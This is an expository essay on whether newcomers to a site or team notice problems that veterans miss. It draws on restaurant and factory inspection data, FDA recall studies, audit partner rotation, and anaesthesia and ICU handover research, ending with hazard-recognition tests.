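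Having authority was not always enough for newcomers either. Helen Moss realized almost as soon as she joined as an executive director that she would have to review nurse numbers. An earlier inquiry criticized how long it then took to achieve anything. Moss needed money and recruits, whereas Mehler could fix his problem by having one valve closed.

Outside overseers can also get used to a problem. The inquiry suspected that conscientious professionals at the deanery had become less concerned about understaffed emergency departments because they were common across the health service. These professionals were new to Stafford's problems, but they had seen the same shortage in many other places.

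### What inquiries leave out

Investigators start from a disaster and work backwards, so they are likely to find anyone who gave a warning. They have much less reason to describe the newcomers who noticed nothing, and no reason to look for people who raised false alarms in places where nothing went wrong.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 1,000 hospital units each take on one new consultant, and 20 of the units are dangerous. The newcomers object in half of the dangerous units and a tenth of the safe ones. That makes 10 correct warnings and 98 false alarms, so an objection has about a 9% chance of being right. Objections are still useful, since a unit picked at random has only a 2% chance of being dangerous. But investigators looking into the 20 dangerous units would find the 10 correct warnings and none of the false alarms, which would make newcomers look far more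 reliable than they are.

If newcomers had no insight and objected in a tenth of units everywhere, inquiries would still find two people who had given warning, and their stories might read much like Bolsin's.

The selection can also make newcomers look less effective than they are. If a new doctor asks an awkward question in her first week and her colleagues fix the problem, nobody holds an inquiry. Collections of disasters therefore overrepresent warnings that failed, and we can't use them to estimate how often people normally listen.

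Witnesses at all three inquiries spoke from memory, after they knew what had happened. At Bristol they disagreed about whether some conversations had taken place, and at Three Mile Island about why someone closed a valve. Documents from the time are better evidence. Bolsin's letter of 1990 and Turner's survey form show what each man thought before any inquiry vindicated him.

Even a perfect record of what newcomers said would not show that being new helped them see the problem. We would also need to know what veterans noticed in the same places and how often each group was wrong. Three Mile Island comes closest to allowing that comparison, because people with different backgrounds looked at the same panels on the same morning. Unlike accident records, however, statistical studies of shift changes can include the many handovers after which nothing went wrong.

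## Inspection data: what a first-time inspector reports that a returning one does not

Official inquiries start from a disaster, but inspection agencies record every visit, including visits to places where nothing ever goes wrong. Agencies also send different people to the same site over the years, so researchers can compare reports by first-time and returning inspectors. In *A Tale of Repetition*, the economists Jin and Lee (2018) did this for Florida restaurants and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had been there before. After allowing for differences between inspectors, the gap was 13 to 18%, which Jin and Lee think comes mostly from closer attention on a first visit.

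Inspectors are good subjects for this question because their reports are a better guide to what they noticed than employees' complaints would be. A restaurant inspector doesn't work for the restaurant, and she has both the duty and the power to report what she finds, although she can still decide to let something pass.

### Restaurant inspections in Florida

Florida's restaurant inspectors arrive unannounced, on average about six months after the previous visit. Jin and Lee analysed records of 426,831 inspections, made by 358 inspectors at 60,976 restaurants between July 2003 and March 2010. They counted an inspector as new to a restaurant if the records contained no earlier visit there by that inspector, which was true of 27% of inspections.

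Few of these inspectors were new to the job, so the study separates being new to a site from being inexperienced. On average, an inspector had already made more than 1,500 inspections in the data, and those with 30 or fewer previous inspections made only 1% of the visits.

The inspection form has 55 items in three categories. The table gives the average number of violations per visit.

| Category | Examples | Returning inspector | New inspector | Raw gap | Gap after controls |
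|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Rodents, bad wiring, inadequate exits | 1.47 | 2.01 | 37% | 17.5% |
| Risk factor | Food at the wrong temperature, unwashed hands | 2.36 | 3.05 | 29% | 14.6% |
| Non-critical | Dirty floors, poor lighting | 3.54 | 4.31 | 22% | 12.7% |
| All | | 7.38 | 9.36 | 27% | 13–18% |

The number of reported violations jumps when a new inspector arrives, falls on her second visit, and then barely changes until somebody replaces her. In one of Jin and Lee's calculations, the number of critical violations falls by 17.8% of the average between her first and second visits, and by only 0.8% between her second and third. Restaurants fix some of what she cites, which could explain why she finds less when she returns, but not why the next new inspector finds more again.

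A drop this sudden seems unlikely to be habituation, since an inspector who has seen a kitchen once, six months ago, has hardly had time to get used to it. Jin and Lee suggest that she checks every corner on her first visit because she doesn't know where the problems are, then concentrates on the places where she found something when she returns. They leave open whether this is a sensible way to save effort or a bias, such as a reluctance to contradict her own earlier report.

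### Separating attention from other causes

The agency might send new inspectors to dirtier restaurants, so Jin and Lee compared each restaurant with itself over time. They also checked whether a bad report made a new inspector more likely at the next visit, and found that each additional violation made one 0.14 percentage points less likely. They then looked at new inspectors who arrived after somebody in the district had left or joined the agency, because such staffing changes don't depend on how clean one restaurant is. Here the gap between new and returning inspectors was about the same size as before for critical violations and risk factors, and almost three times as large for non-critical violations. Matching visits with a similar predicted chance of a new inspector gave the same general result.

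To deal with differences between inspectors, they fitted an equation to each category of violation. Without the minor control variables, it is

log(expected violations) = restaurant + month + s + h(s − s′) + a·New + b·New·L + c·L.

The first two terms give each restaurant and each month its own level. The current inspector's usual strictness is s, which Jin and Lee estimated from her inspections at all restaurants, and s′ is the previous inspector's. New is 1 for a new inspector and 0 for a returning one. L is the number of times the previous inspector had visited.

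Inspectors vary enormously in strictness, so a newcomer may just be stricter than the person she replaces. Since s accounts for an inspector's strictness across all her visits, a and b measure only what is different about a first visit. For critical violations, a is 0.1508 and b is 0.0102. If the previous inspector had visited once, a new one reports e^(0.1508 + 0.0102) = 1.175 times as many violations as an equally strict predecessor would have reported on a return visit, or 17.5% more. If the predecessor had visited five times, the new inspector reports 22% more.

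Restaurants may also adapt to an inspector they know. If she cares about bathrooms and is relaxed about fridges, the staff will scrub the bathrooms, and a successor who checks fridges will find many problems. The term h(s − s′) measures whether a new inspector who follows a lenient one finds even more violations than her own strictness predicts. The effect was small. A new inspector 65% stricter than her predecessor would find an additional 1.9% of critical violations. There was no effect for risk factors, and the effect was reversed for non-critical violations.

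That test works on whole categories, so it could miss a restaurant that adapts to an inspector's favourite items within a category. Jin and Lee repeated the analysis for four commonly cited items. New inspectors reported more of all four, with gaps ranging from 3.8% for the cleanliness of surfaces that touch food to 16.7% for labelling and date marking. For three of the items, the gap was smaller than for the category as a whole, so 13 to 18% may somewhat overestimate the effect of attention.

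The last rival explanation is regulatory capture, in which an inspector comes to serve the business she should be policing. Jin and Lee rejected it based on how the system works, without a statistical test. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, the average fine was $861, and a separate branch of the agency set the amount. Restaurants therefore had little to gain from a bribe, and one that wanted to offer it should have done so on the first visit. This is a good argument against corruption, but an inspector who has come to like the manager may still overlook a dirty shelf without getting anything in return.

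Jin and Lee acknowledged this more openly in a 2014 draft, which used the same data and reached the same estimates but started from a game-theory model in which restaurants choose how much to clean and inspectors choose how hard to look. They allowed that new inspectors might find less because they do not know the kitchen. They called the remaining gap the "fresh-eye effect" and defined it to include being less willing to hide violations. The 2018 version attributes the same gap to "diminishing inspector attention", a narrower term. The study measures noticing violations and being willing to write them down together.

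Jin and Lee conclude that attention explains about 48 to 67% of the raw gap. They got this range by dividing 13% and 18% by the overall gap of 27%. Dividing each category's figure by its own raw gap gives 47 to 58%, so attention accounts for roughly half.

### Trivia, and knowing where to look

The Florida figures suggest that new inspectors were not just adding trivial violations to their reports. Just under 40% of the two additional violations they reported per visit were non-critical, compared with 48% of the violations returning inspectors reported. The gap between new and returning inspectors was also widest for critical violations, both before and after the controls. But these are the agency's labels, and a critical violation can still be minor. Jin and Lee also had no data on whether anyone fell ill.

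The objection applies more strongly to inspectors who are new to the job. Those who had done 30 or fewer inspections reported 18 to 27% more violations than experienced colleagues, in addition to any effect of being new to the restaurant. Jin and Lee point out that these inspectors have the freshest memory of their training. An older explanation is that beginners lack the confidence to judge which breaches are risky, so they cite everything.

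Defenders of returning inspectors argue that they know where to look, and Jin and Lee's account of how they search implies the same. In an invented example, a kitchen has 20 faults, 12 in places where earlier visits found problems and 8 elsewhere. The returning inspector checks the known places thoroughly and finds 9 of the 12, but none of the other 8. A new inspector finds half of the faults everywhere, 6 in the known places and 4 elsewhere, for a total of 10. Their totals are almost the same, but the new inspector finds four faults that her colleague would keep missing year after year. She also misses half of the faults in the known places, where her colleague misses only a quarter. Alternating the two would work better than sending either one every time.

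Nobody can tell from the Florida totals how far new and returning inspectors find different things.

### Factory auditors

Private auditors who check working conditions for big brands show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries that one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked for child labour, unpaid wages and safety hazards, including blocked or locked exits. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or 6.2 instead of the average 6.5.

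Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself and accounted for later audits finding fewer problems as factories fix them. The company told them that it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably wasn't choosing the worst factories for auditors who hadn't been there before. The difference may be small partly because a team counted as familiar even if only one member had visited before, so the others could still have had fresh eyes.

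Teams with longer-serving auditors also reported more violations, though each additional year added less than the one before. Each additional training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with another 0.14 violations, so two courses would roughly make up for having a returning auditor. In Florida, however, beginners reported more violations than their experienced colleagues. This may be because finding a faulty fridge takes less skill than detecting child workers whom a factory manager has sent home for the day. The company's managers said auditors learn to detect such concealment through experience. On this evidence, the best choice for a factory is an experienced, well-trained auditor who has never visited the site.

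Finding more violations does not guarantee that anyone corrects them. In separate work, Short and colleagues found that factories later improved more when auditors were highly trained and when the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach, especially when both were true. A company that replaces its auditors to avoid cosy relationships may therefore want to keep some of the cooperation.

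### Recalls of medical devices

A falling number of violations can mean that a site has improved or that the inspector has stopped noticing violations. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) avoided this ambiguity by checking whether medical device plants later had product recalls, which Ball considers "hard to manipulate". According to *UI study* (2017), a trade-press report in Cutting Tool Engineering, the data covered 4,767 inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants between 2000 and 2006.

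Recalls occurred at a 21% higher rate after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and at a 57% higher rate after the third. When the investigator was new to the plant, a good inspection grade predicted a 31% lower risk of recall than a bad one. From the second visit on, the grade did not predict recall risk.

Ball and colleagues addressed the possibility that the FDA kept sending the same investigators back to plants that were already in trouble. They controlled for each plant's recalls over the previous three years, and found that the grade at the last inspection did not predict how familiar the next investigator would be with the plant. The pattern also held when they looked only at routine surveillance inspections. However, the figure for third visits is based on only 171 of the inspections.

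Their online appendix shows that returning investigators gave the worst grade about as often as newcomers did. This complicates the idea of tired eyes, because investigators who had simply stopped noticing problems should have given that grade less often. Perhaps the returning investigators were as severe as before but directed their criticism less well. Siemsen suggests that a familiar investigator lets the plant relax its standards, in which case the plant changes as well as the investigator.

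The appendix also separates two kinds of return visit. In 1,147 cases, the investigator had also made the previous inspection, and these visits account for the higher recall hazard. In the other 423, someone else had inspected the plant in between, and these visits were associated with a lower hazard. Familiarity with a plant therefore doesn't seem harmful in itself. A colleague's visit may catch what the regular investigator misses.

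### Changing the audit partner

Mandatory rotation has been tested in company auditing. Many countries require an audit partner, the senior accountant responsible for checking a company's accounts, to hand over to someone else after a fixed number of years, generally five in China. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used an unusual Chinese record of the profits companies reported before the audit. If the audited figure was different, the auditor had found a misstatement and had it corrected.

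CUHK Business School's *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* reports on a sample of 6,341 yearly accounts from 2006 to 2010. Corrections were significantly more frequent in a new partner's first year, as one would expect from fresh eyes. But they were also more frequent in the departing partner's last year, when the partner had known the client for years and no longer had fresh eyes. Zhang attributes this to departing partners cleaning up the accounts because a successor might find what they had let through and damage their reputation in the firm.

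So partners who had grown familiar with a client could still find misstatements when they had a reason to. At least part of the apparent decline in attention in other studies may be a decline in effort, or a growing willingness to tolerate problems. A rotation rule can therefore also help before any newcomer arrives.

Other audit research supports rotation less strongly. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, found that audit quality improved for three years after 273 Chinese companies changed audit partners. The improvement was strongest in provinces with weakly developed legal systems and many competing auditors, and it did not appear where legal conventions were more developed.

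In the United States, Gipper, Hail and Leuz found no evidence in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a fresh look helped. The study covered 3,300 companies and 2,385 compulsory changes of partner between 2008 and 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor. These findings are not surprising if rotation helps mainly where other checks are weak. The researchers also found evidence of "shadowing", in which firms prepare the next partner before the handover. This preserves knowledge of the client but may also make the successor's look less fresh.

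### What rotation costs

Zhang accepts that a new partner may miss problems because they know the client less well. Auditors in the American study worked more hours after a compulsory change, which suggests that somebody had to relearn the client. Managers at factory-auditing firms told Short and colleagues that sending the same person back can make an audit quicker and cheaper.

The FDA's main cost of never sending an investigator back to the same plant would be travel. Ball and his co-authors estimated that this policy would add $800,000 a year in travel expenses and prevent about 100 recalls, a fifth of the total. This is a projection from past records, and it assumes that familiarity caused the additional recalls.

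Jin and Lee simulated a similar policy in Florida. Assigning inspectors at random within each district would raise the share of visits by a new inspector from 27% to over 80%, and inspectors would report 11 to 18% more violations. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one would have an effect 12 to 17 times as large, but nobody knows whether training could achieve that. It would also triple the average number of critical violations reported per visit, from 1.6 to 5.0, and some of those additional reports might well be trivial. Making everyone as strict as the average inspector would slightly reduce the number of violations reported.

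An inspector new to a kitchen may overlook something, but she isn't cooking the food. Newcomers to a hospital or airline team also have to do the work.

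## Shift and crew changes: when a new team helps and when it harms

An anaesthetist who takes over halfway through an operation may notice a slow fall in blood pressure that her colleague missed, but she may not know that the patient reacted badly to a drug an hour earlier. A change of shift or crew both brings fresh eyes and loses knowledge, and studies that count deaths and complications usually measure only the net effect. Hospital studies have found results ranging from fewer deaths to more, depending partly on how the change happened and partly on how well researchers could separate its effect from the reasons for it.

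### Relief in the operating room

In the 1970s, American anaesthetists normally stayed with a patient for the whole operation. Jeffrey Cooper and his colleagues were the first to study what happened when somebody else took over partway through. For a paper published in 1978, they interviewed 47 anaesthetists at one urban teaching hospital and collected reports of 359 preventable mishaps that had harmed a patient or could have. Human error played a part in 82% of the mishaps, often through a disconnected breathing tube or a mixed-up syringe.

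The findings favored relief at that hospital, but early results from a second one showed that staff changes had caused as many incidents as they had revealed. Cooper's team suspected that the two hospitals transferred responsibility differently, and concluded that relief was good practice only if the person leaving carefully handed over both information and authority.

Agarwala and Lane-Fall (2017), in *The Evidence Base for Optimal Conduct of Handoffs*, cite Cooper's larger 1982 study of more than 1,000 incidents, 96 of which were associated with relief. In 28 of those, the relieving anaesthetist discovered an error or other lapse in care, such as an empty vaporizer (the device that supplies anaesthetic gas). In 10, the changeover contributed to the problem. The other 58 fell into neither group.

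The ratio of almost three to one shows that newcomers do catch errors, but it is weak evidence that relief makes operations safer. Anaesthetists reported the incidents from memory, and a colleague spotting an empty vaporizer is easy to remember. If someone forgets to mention an allergy and the patient falls ill two days later, nobody may trace the illness to the changeover. Cooper's team had warned in 1978 that the interviews captured an unknown fraction of what had happened, so only relative frequencies were meaningful. Freund, Rousseau and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors*, later cited the 1982 study as showing that adverse events were less common when a relieving anaesthetist was involved. A collection of incidents can't show that, because it leaves out the operations in which nothing went wrong.

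By 1989 Cooper had come to believe that "relief is probably better than no relief", but that relief done unsafely is probably worse than none.

He was writing about short breaks, after which the first anaesthetist returns. A much larger 2016 study by Terekhov and colleagues supports him. Among more than 140,000 operations at an academic medical centre, short breaks were associated with a 6.7% reduction in adverse outcomes, whereas the number of permanent handovers made no difference. Breaks may help because a second person checks the patient and the one who knows the history returns rested. But Agarwala and Lane-Fall point out that a department able to give breaks may also have enough staff to help in a crisis. An anaesthetist is also unlikely to take a break while the patient is unstable, so operations with breaks may have been going better already.

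### A second look at night

The most favourable evidence for newcomers in medicine comes from an intensive care unit. In *Nighttime Cross-Coverage is Associated with Decreased ICU Mortality*, Amaral, Barros and colleagues (2014) followed 629 consecutive admissions of patients who stayed at least 48 hours in one academic hospital. The doctor in charge at night was a fellow, a qualified doctor training in intensive care. On some nights the fellow had also treated the patient during the day, while on others the fellow was "cross-covering" and knew the patient only through a handover.

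| Outcome | With a cross-covering fellow | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of dying in intensive care, per day of cross-cover | 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77) | 0.60 to 0.99 |
| Decisions made at night | 19.3%, against 10.4% (odds ratio 2.02) | 1.03 to 3.95 |
| Opioid painkillers at night, in fentanyl equivalents | 10.2 micrograms per hour more | 1.4 to 19.0 |
| Transfusions at night | 465 ml more | 98 to 832 |

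For a patient with a 20% risk of dying, 23% lower odds would mean a risk of about 16%. That would be a large effect for one night's change of doctor, and the confidence interval only just excludes no effect.

Amaral and colleagues suggest that the covering fellow took a "second look" and corrected the daytime doctor's mistakes in thinking. The greater number of decisions fits this. Perez D'Empaire and Amaral (2017) add in *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit* that the incoming doctors ordered more tests and changed treatment more often. These newcomers also had an advantage over most of the people in the accident inquiries, because a fellow in charge for the night who thinks the diagnosis is wrong can order a scan without first persuading anyone.

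The results in the table may have other explanations. A doctor who doesn't know a patient might give more painkillers and blood just to be safe, so more decisions are not necessarily better ones. Nobody assigned fellows to patients at random, so the nights with cross-cover may have differed in how busy the unit was, how ill the patients were or how good the fellow was. A patient who dies on the third day has also had fewer chances of cross-cover than one who recovers over two weeks. Unless the analysis fully corrects for this, cross-cover will look protective simply because patients who survive longer are more likely to receive it. Even if the effect is real, it may not apply to other hospitals, because this one's fellows may hand over unusually well or its daytime doctors may leave more than usual to correct.

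*Comparing mortality among adult, general intensive care units in England* found no relation between mortality and the number of days in a row that one specialist stayed in charge, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. This gives some reason for caution, because if a second look regularly saved lives, units with longer stretches might be expected to do worse. The test is indirect, though, since a junior doctor may bring a fresh view at night whoever is in charge by day.

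A randomized trial of night staffing at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether a senior doctor should be present, not whether patients benefit when somebody new reconsiders their case, so it does not contradict Amaral as directly as it may seem to. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the hospital alternated week by week between having a specialist in the unit from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. and having the daytime specialists and fellows available by telephone or pager. Among 1,598 patients, deaths, length of stay and readmissions did not differ between the two arrangements. Because 61% of the patients arrived at night, the night specialist was often making the first assessment, with no earlier judgement to correct.

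### Checking without taking over

A second doctor can review a case while the first one keeps it, which provides fresh eyes without losing what the first doctor knows. French researchers tested this in six emergency departments. Emergency patients are a good group to study because, as Freund and colleagues note, often only one doctor sees them.

Three times a day, doctors in the trial met in pairs and described their current patients to each other, covering each patient's age, complaint, findings, test results, treatment and plan. The listener then commented. Some checks took only seconds. In one example from the protocol, a doctor plans to admit a woman with lung disease and a temperature of 38.2°C, and mentions only an inhaled drug. The other doctor asks what treatment has been started, then suggests antibiotics and a steroid.

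In *Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018), each department spent one ten-day period with cross-checking and one without, in random order. Reviewers who did not know which period each record came from examined the records of 1,680 patients. They found adverse events in 6.4% of patients with cross-checking and 10.7% without, a relative reduction of 40% (95% confidence interval 12 to 59%). These included near misses, errors that could have caused harm but did not, which accounted for most of the improvement. Preventable harm fell by 29%, but the confidence interval ran from a 57% reduction to an 18% increase.

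This is better evidence than Amaral's that a second opinion prevents errors, though the colleague's fresh view may not be the only reason. Explaining a plan aloud can expose a gap before the listener speaks. Doctors who know that someone will question them every few hours may also be more careful in between. The researchers placed a technician in the department during both periods to control for the effect of being observed, but only one period included the questioning.

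The checkers normally relied on their colleagues' accounts instead of examining the patients themselves. A checker working from a description can notice a missing antibiotic, but not a rash that the first doctor overlooked. Vaughan found the same weakness in NASA's launch reviews.

### Handovers during surgery

In a complete handover, the person who knows the patient leaves for good, so the newcomer's fresh view has to make up for the loss of that knowledge. Most studies of complete handovers during surgery have found them associated with harm.

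*Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care* (Saager, Hesler and colleagues, 2014) analysed 135,810 operations at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. The share of patients who died in hospital or had a major complication rose steadily with the number of handovers, from 8.8% with none to 11.6% with one and 21.2% with four or more. The pattern was no better for experienced anaesthetists than for trainees. The clinic had no script or checklist for handovers, and the study did not count breaks of less than 40 minutes taken by trainees and nurse anaesthetists as handovers.

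Long operations involve more handovers and are also more dangerous, so Saager and colleagues adjusted for duration, starting time, diagnosis, type of procedure and the patient's age and health. Before adjustment, the odds were 36% higher with one handover than with none. After adjustment, each additional handover was associated with an 8% increase in the odds, so most of the apparent harm came from differences between the operations. Imperfect adjustment could account for some or all of the rest, because one of two operations with the same diagnosis, procedure and length may have gone badly in a way that the database doesn't record.

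The problem is probably worse in places where handovers are rare. In Ontario, Canada, fewer than 2% of patients having major surgery changed anaesthetist, so a handover there may mean that an operation has overrun or that a case needs someone with different skills. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, a study of 102,156 heart operations in the province, found a higher risk of death after a handover, both at 30 days and at one year. An earlier Ontario study by Jones and colleagues covered 313,066 patients having various kinds of major surgery. *Enhancing Physician Satisfaction and Patient Safety Through an Artificial Intelligence–Driven Scheduling System* summarizes its estimate as one additional patient harmed for every 15 handed over.

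Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, pooled 14 studies with more than a million patients and estimated that deaths and complications combined were 44% higher after an anesthesia handover during surgery. That figure is doubtful, because the review's own table lists six of the eight studies behind it with adjusted odds between 11% lower and 12% higher after a handover, and a weighted average of mostly small effects should not come out at 44%. The pooled figure may reflect raw rates, which would not account for the longer and riskier operations that the original researchers had tried to adjust for. Zou and colleagues advise against reading the association as cause and effect, and report that the studies disagree far more than chance would explain.

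### The HandiCAP trial

Randomly assigning patients to have a handover or not avoids these problems. *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (Meersch et al., 2022) reports the HandiCAP trial, which did this at 12 German centres. The trial enrolled 1,817 patients with serious existing illness who were about to have major surgery expected to last at least two hours. Half were assigned to have one anaesthetist throughout and half to have a complete handover, which typically came about two hours and 20 minutes into the anaesthetic.

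| Within 30 days | Handover | No handover | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, readmission or serious complication | 30% | 33% | −2.5 (−6.8 to 1.9) |
| Death | 2.1% | 3.4% | −1.3 (−2.8 to 0.2) |
| Readmission | 13% | 16% | −2.7 (−5.9 to 0.6) |
| Serious complication | 22% | 22% | 0.3 (−3.6 to 4.1) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The Ontario estimate of one additional harmed patient in 15 would be an increase of almost 7 percentage points, and the trial makes an effect that large very unlikely for similar patients and hospitals. The trial does not contradict the Cleveland result, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.72 to 1.10, which allows for an 8% increase in the odds as well as a considerable benefit.

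The trial also can't show whether handovers had no effect or had good and bad effects that cancelled out. Relieving anaesthetists could have caught errors in some patients' care and lost vital information about others, and the totals would look the same.

Conditions in the trial were fairly favourable to handovers. In addition to the anaesthetist beside the patient, a supervising anaesthetist covered three or four operating rooms, so some knowledge of the case could remain after the handover. In a talk summarized by Rethinking Clinical Trials, Melanie Meersch-Dini, who led the trial, said that her team had told anaesthetists what information to pass on, but not how. She also said that the trial excluded night and weekend operations, when tiredness and stress might make a handover more dangerous. They might equally make it more valuable, since the departing anaesthetist would be more tired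 too.

According to ESAIC, Europe's professional society for anaesthesia and intensive care, the anaesthetist in the room did not know whether a patient was in the study, but the supervisor had to know to arrange the handover. A supervisor who expected trouble could have watched those patients more closely.

### Crews who have never flown together

When the anaesthetist changes in an operating room, the surgeon and nurses usually stay, so the newcomer joins an existing team. An airline captain and first officer who meet for the first time on the morning of a flight, however, have no established way of working together that either could see with fresh eyes, and they have to coordinate from the first minute.

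*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, covered accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part (37 of them, according to the Flight Safety Foundation). People often cite it for the finding that many of these accidents happened on a crew's first day together.

Such a finding means little unless we know what share of all flying takes place on a crew's first day together. Suppose 40% of accidents happen on first days. If every crew stays together for four days and flies the same amount each day, first days make up a quarter of all flying, and their accident rate is twice that of later days. If crews stay together for only two days, first days make up half of all flying, and their accident rate is a third lower than that of second days. With at most 37 accidents, a few cases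 could also change the share considerably.

A simulator avoids this difficulty because researchers can watch every crew, including those that do well. In *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*, Foushee and colleagues (1986) put 20 volunteer airline crews through a realistic simulated flight for NASA. To find out how dangerous tiredness was, they tested some crews straight after a trip of several days and others after time off. The crews fresh from a trip were more tired, as expected, but generally performed better. The researchers thought these crews coordinated better because they had just been flying together.

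Twenty crews is a small sample, and the tired ones had also had several days' recent practice at flying. Still, the result counts against the idea that newness is good for safety in general. An unexpected fault in a simulator is new to everyone on board, so an outsider's view adds little, while knowing how a colleague works helps at once. A few days together may also teach a first officer whether the captain welcomes a challenge, which is how Edmondson thinks psychological safety develops. But because the tired crews had been together for only a few days, the result doesn't show how crews perform after flying together for years, when they may have drifted into bad habits.

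### What makes a changeover safe

One hospital case shows how a capable newcomer can do harm. *Tacit Handover, Overt Mishap* (Cooper and Kamdar, 2010) describes a man with a thin drainage tube in his lower spine. An anaesthetist had tried to pull it out, felt it stretch and stopped. A neurosurgeon advised trying again under general anaesthetic, and both doctors wrote the plan in the patient's notes. Five anaesthetists discussed it the next morning, but the operation was delayed until the end of the day, when a sixth came on duty for the night. She had experience with such tubes and offered to take the case. The head anaesthetist agreed and told her nothing more. She didn't read the notes, and she pulled on the tube while the patient was awake. It broke, and the neurosurgeon had to remove the piece left in his spine.

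She was an expert with fresh eyes, like the supervisor who came in for the next shift at Three Mile Island, but she didn't know the one fact that made this drain different from the others she had removed. Cooper and Kamdar note in hindsight that the scheduled operating room was a clue, because doctors don't normally schedule one to take out a spinal drain. She knew enough to find this odd, but she didn't ask about it. They suggest that doctors can be reluctant to ask questions whose answers seem obvious, especially when asking someone senior.

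A complete handover would have prevented the accident, and some evidence suggests that better handovers help in general. Perez D'Empaire and Amaral cite I-PASS, a programme that gave children's doctors a standard structure for handovers. Medical errors fell by 23% after it was introduced, but this was a before-and-after comparison, and the programme included several other changes. According to Agarwala and Lane-Fall, researchers have compared standard handovers with unstructured ones but have not compared different standard handovers with each other, so nobody knows which parts of a good handover matter most.

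However, a fuller handover may make it harder for a newcomer to see the case with fresh eyes, because the outgoing doctor passes on conclusions as well as facts. Perez D'Empaire and Amaral warn that an unclear diagnosis can become an established one during a handover simply because of how a colleague describes the case. A newcomer who hears "pneumonia" stated much more confidently than the evidence justifies is poorly placed to question the diagnosis.

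A good handover separates what people have observed and done from what they think it means, and leaves the interpretation open to argument. Withholding information to keep the newcomer independent would be dangerous. Perez D'Empaire and Amaral want handovers of complicated patients to be a conversation in which both doctors discuss the diagnosis. Cooper and Kamdar suggest that the usual order may be wrong, and that the incoming person should perhaps review a list and ask questions before the outgoing one reports. Observers of space shuttle mission control, nuclear plants and dispatch centres found that incoming staff routinely reviewed the data for themselves. They also found face-to-face questioning and a clear moment at which responsibility passed.

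Timing also matters. Staff in those control rooms delayed handovers during critical activities, when a newcomer has no time to look around and a gap in the team's knowledge is most dangerous. A newcomer who arrives in the middle of an emergency has only minutes, whereas the relieving anaesthetist in HandiCAP typically had about two hours left with the patient and the fellow in Amaral's unit had a night.

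The hospital evidence best supports having a second person question a plan while the first remains responsible. When the first person has to leave, the newcomer most needs the facts that are not visible in the room, and then enough time and authority to check the conclusions passed on with them. None of these studies recorded what each person saw, but tests of hazard recognition do so by showing novices and veterans the same scene.

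## Hazard-recognition tests: what novices and veterans each miss

In hazard-recognition tests, novices and veterans look at the same pictures or film, and researchers count the hazards each group finds. Novices do not generally find more than veterans. Experienced drivers react to hazards sooner, experienced miners find slightly more of them, and trained safety specialists tend to do best. Other experiments show that people also learn through experience to ignore things, including some that matter.

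### Where veterans do better

The gap is large in driving. In *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers*, novices watching driving scenes in a brain scanner took 3.58 seconds on average to react to a hazard, while experienced drivers took 1.32. According to *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, many video studies have found that young novices spot a hazard about as quickly as experienced drivers but take longer to respond to it. This suggests that novices are not looking in the wrong place. For example, a novice may notice a ball rolling into the road but fail to expect, as an experienced driver does, that a child will follow it.

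Wu, Sun and Gu (2021), in *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, warn that reaction-time tests may fail to separate novices from veterans in developing countries, where drivers meet hazards more often. Novices there might learn faster, or veterans might stop reacting to hazards they see every day.

The gap is smaller in mining. Eiter, Bellanca and colleagues (2018), in *Recognizing Mine Site Hazards*, had 49 people stand inside a curved screen about ten metres across and search 32 panoramic images of a stone quarry. Eight images had no hazards. The other 24 had 101 in total, including an obstructed fire extinguisher and an uncovered hole in the floor. Participants pressed a button for each hazard they saw, while eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

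| Group | People | Average years in mining | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety professionals | 12 | 20.3 | 61% |
| Experienced miners | 11 | 13.8 | 56% |
| Inexperienced miners | 12 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Students | 14 | 0.7 | 47% |

Only the gap between safety professionals and students was statistically significant, so the six-point difference between experienced and inexperienced miners could be due to chance. Researchers have used 90% as the standard for mastery, but nobody found more than 78% of the hazards.

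Training in safety may matter more than years on the job. Eiter and colleagues cite a construction study by Perlman and colleagues in which safety directors found more hazards than either site superintendents or civil engineering students. Perlman's team had expected the superintendents to find the most.

*An Investigation on the Influence of Operation Experience on Virtual Hazard Perception* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found something similar when 25 electrical workers searched three computer-drawn scenes containing 17 hazards. Safety experts did best. Workers with at least five years' experience missed significantly fewer hazards than those with less than a year, but when workers called something a hazard, the two groups were about equally likely to be right. Li and colleagues conclude that years of work do not necessarily help people recognize hazards, which understates the veterans'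 advantage, since they did find more. Veterans also started with the equipment and novices with the surroundings, so if both were interrupted they might leave different things unchecked.

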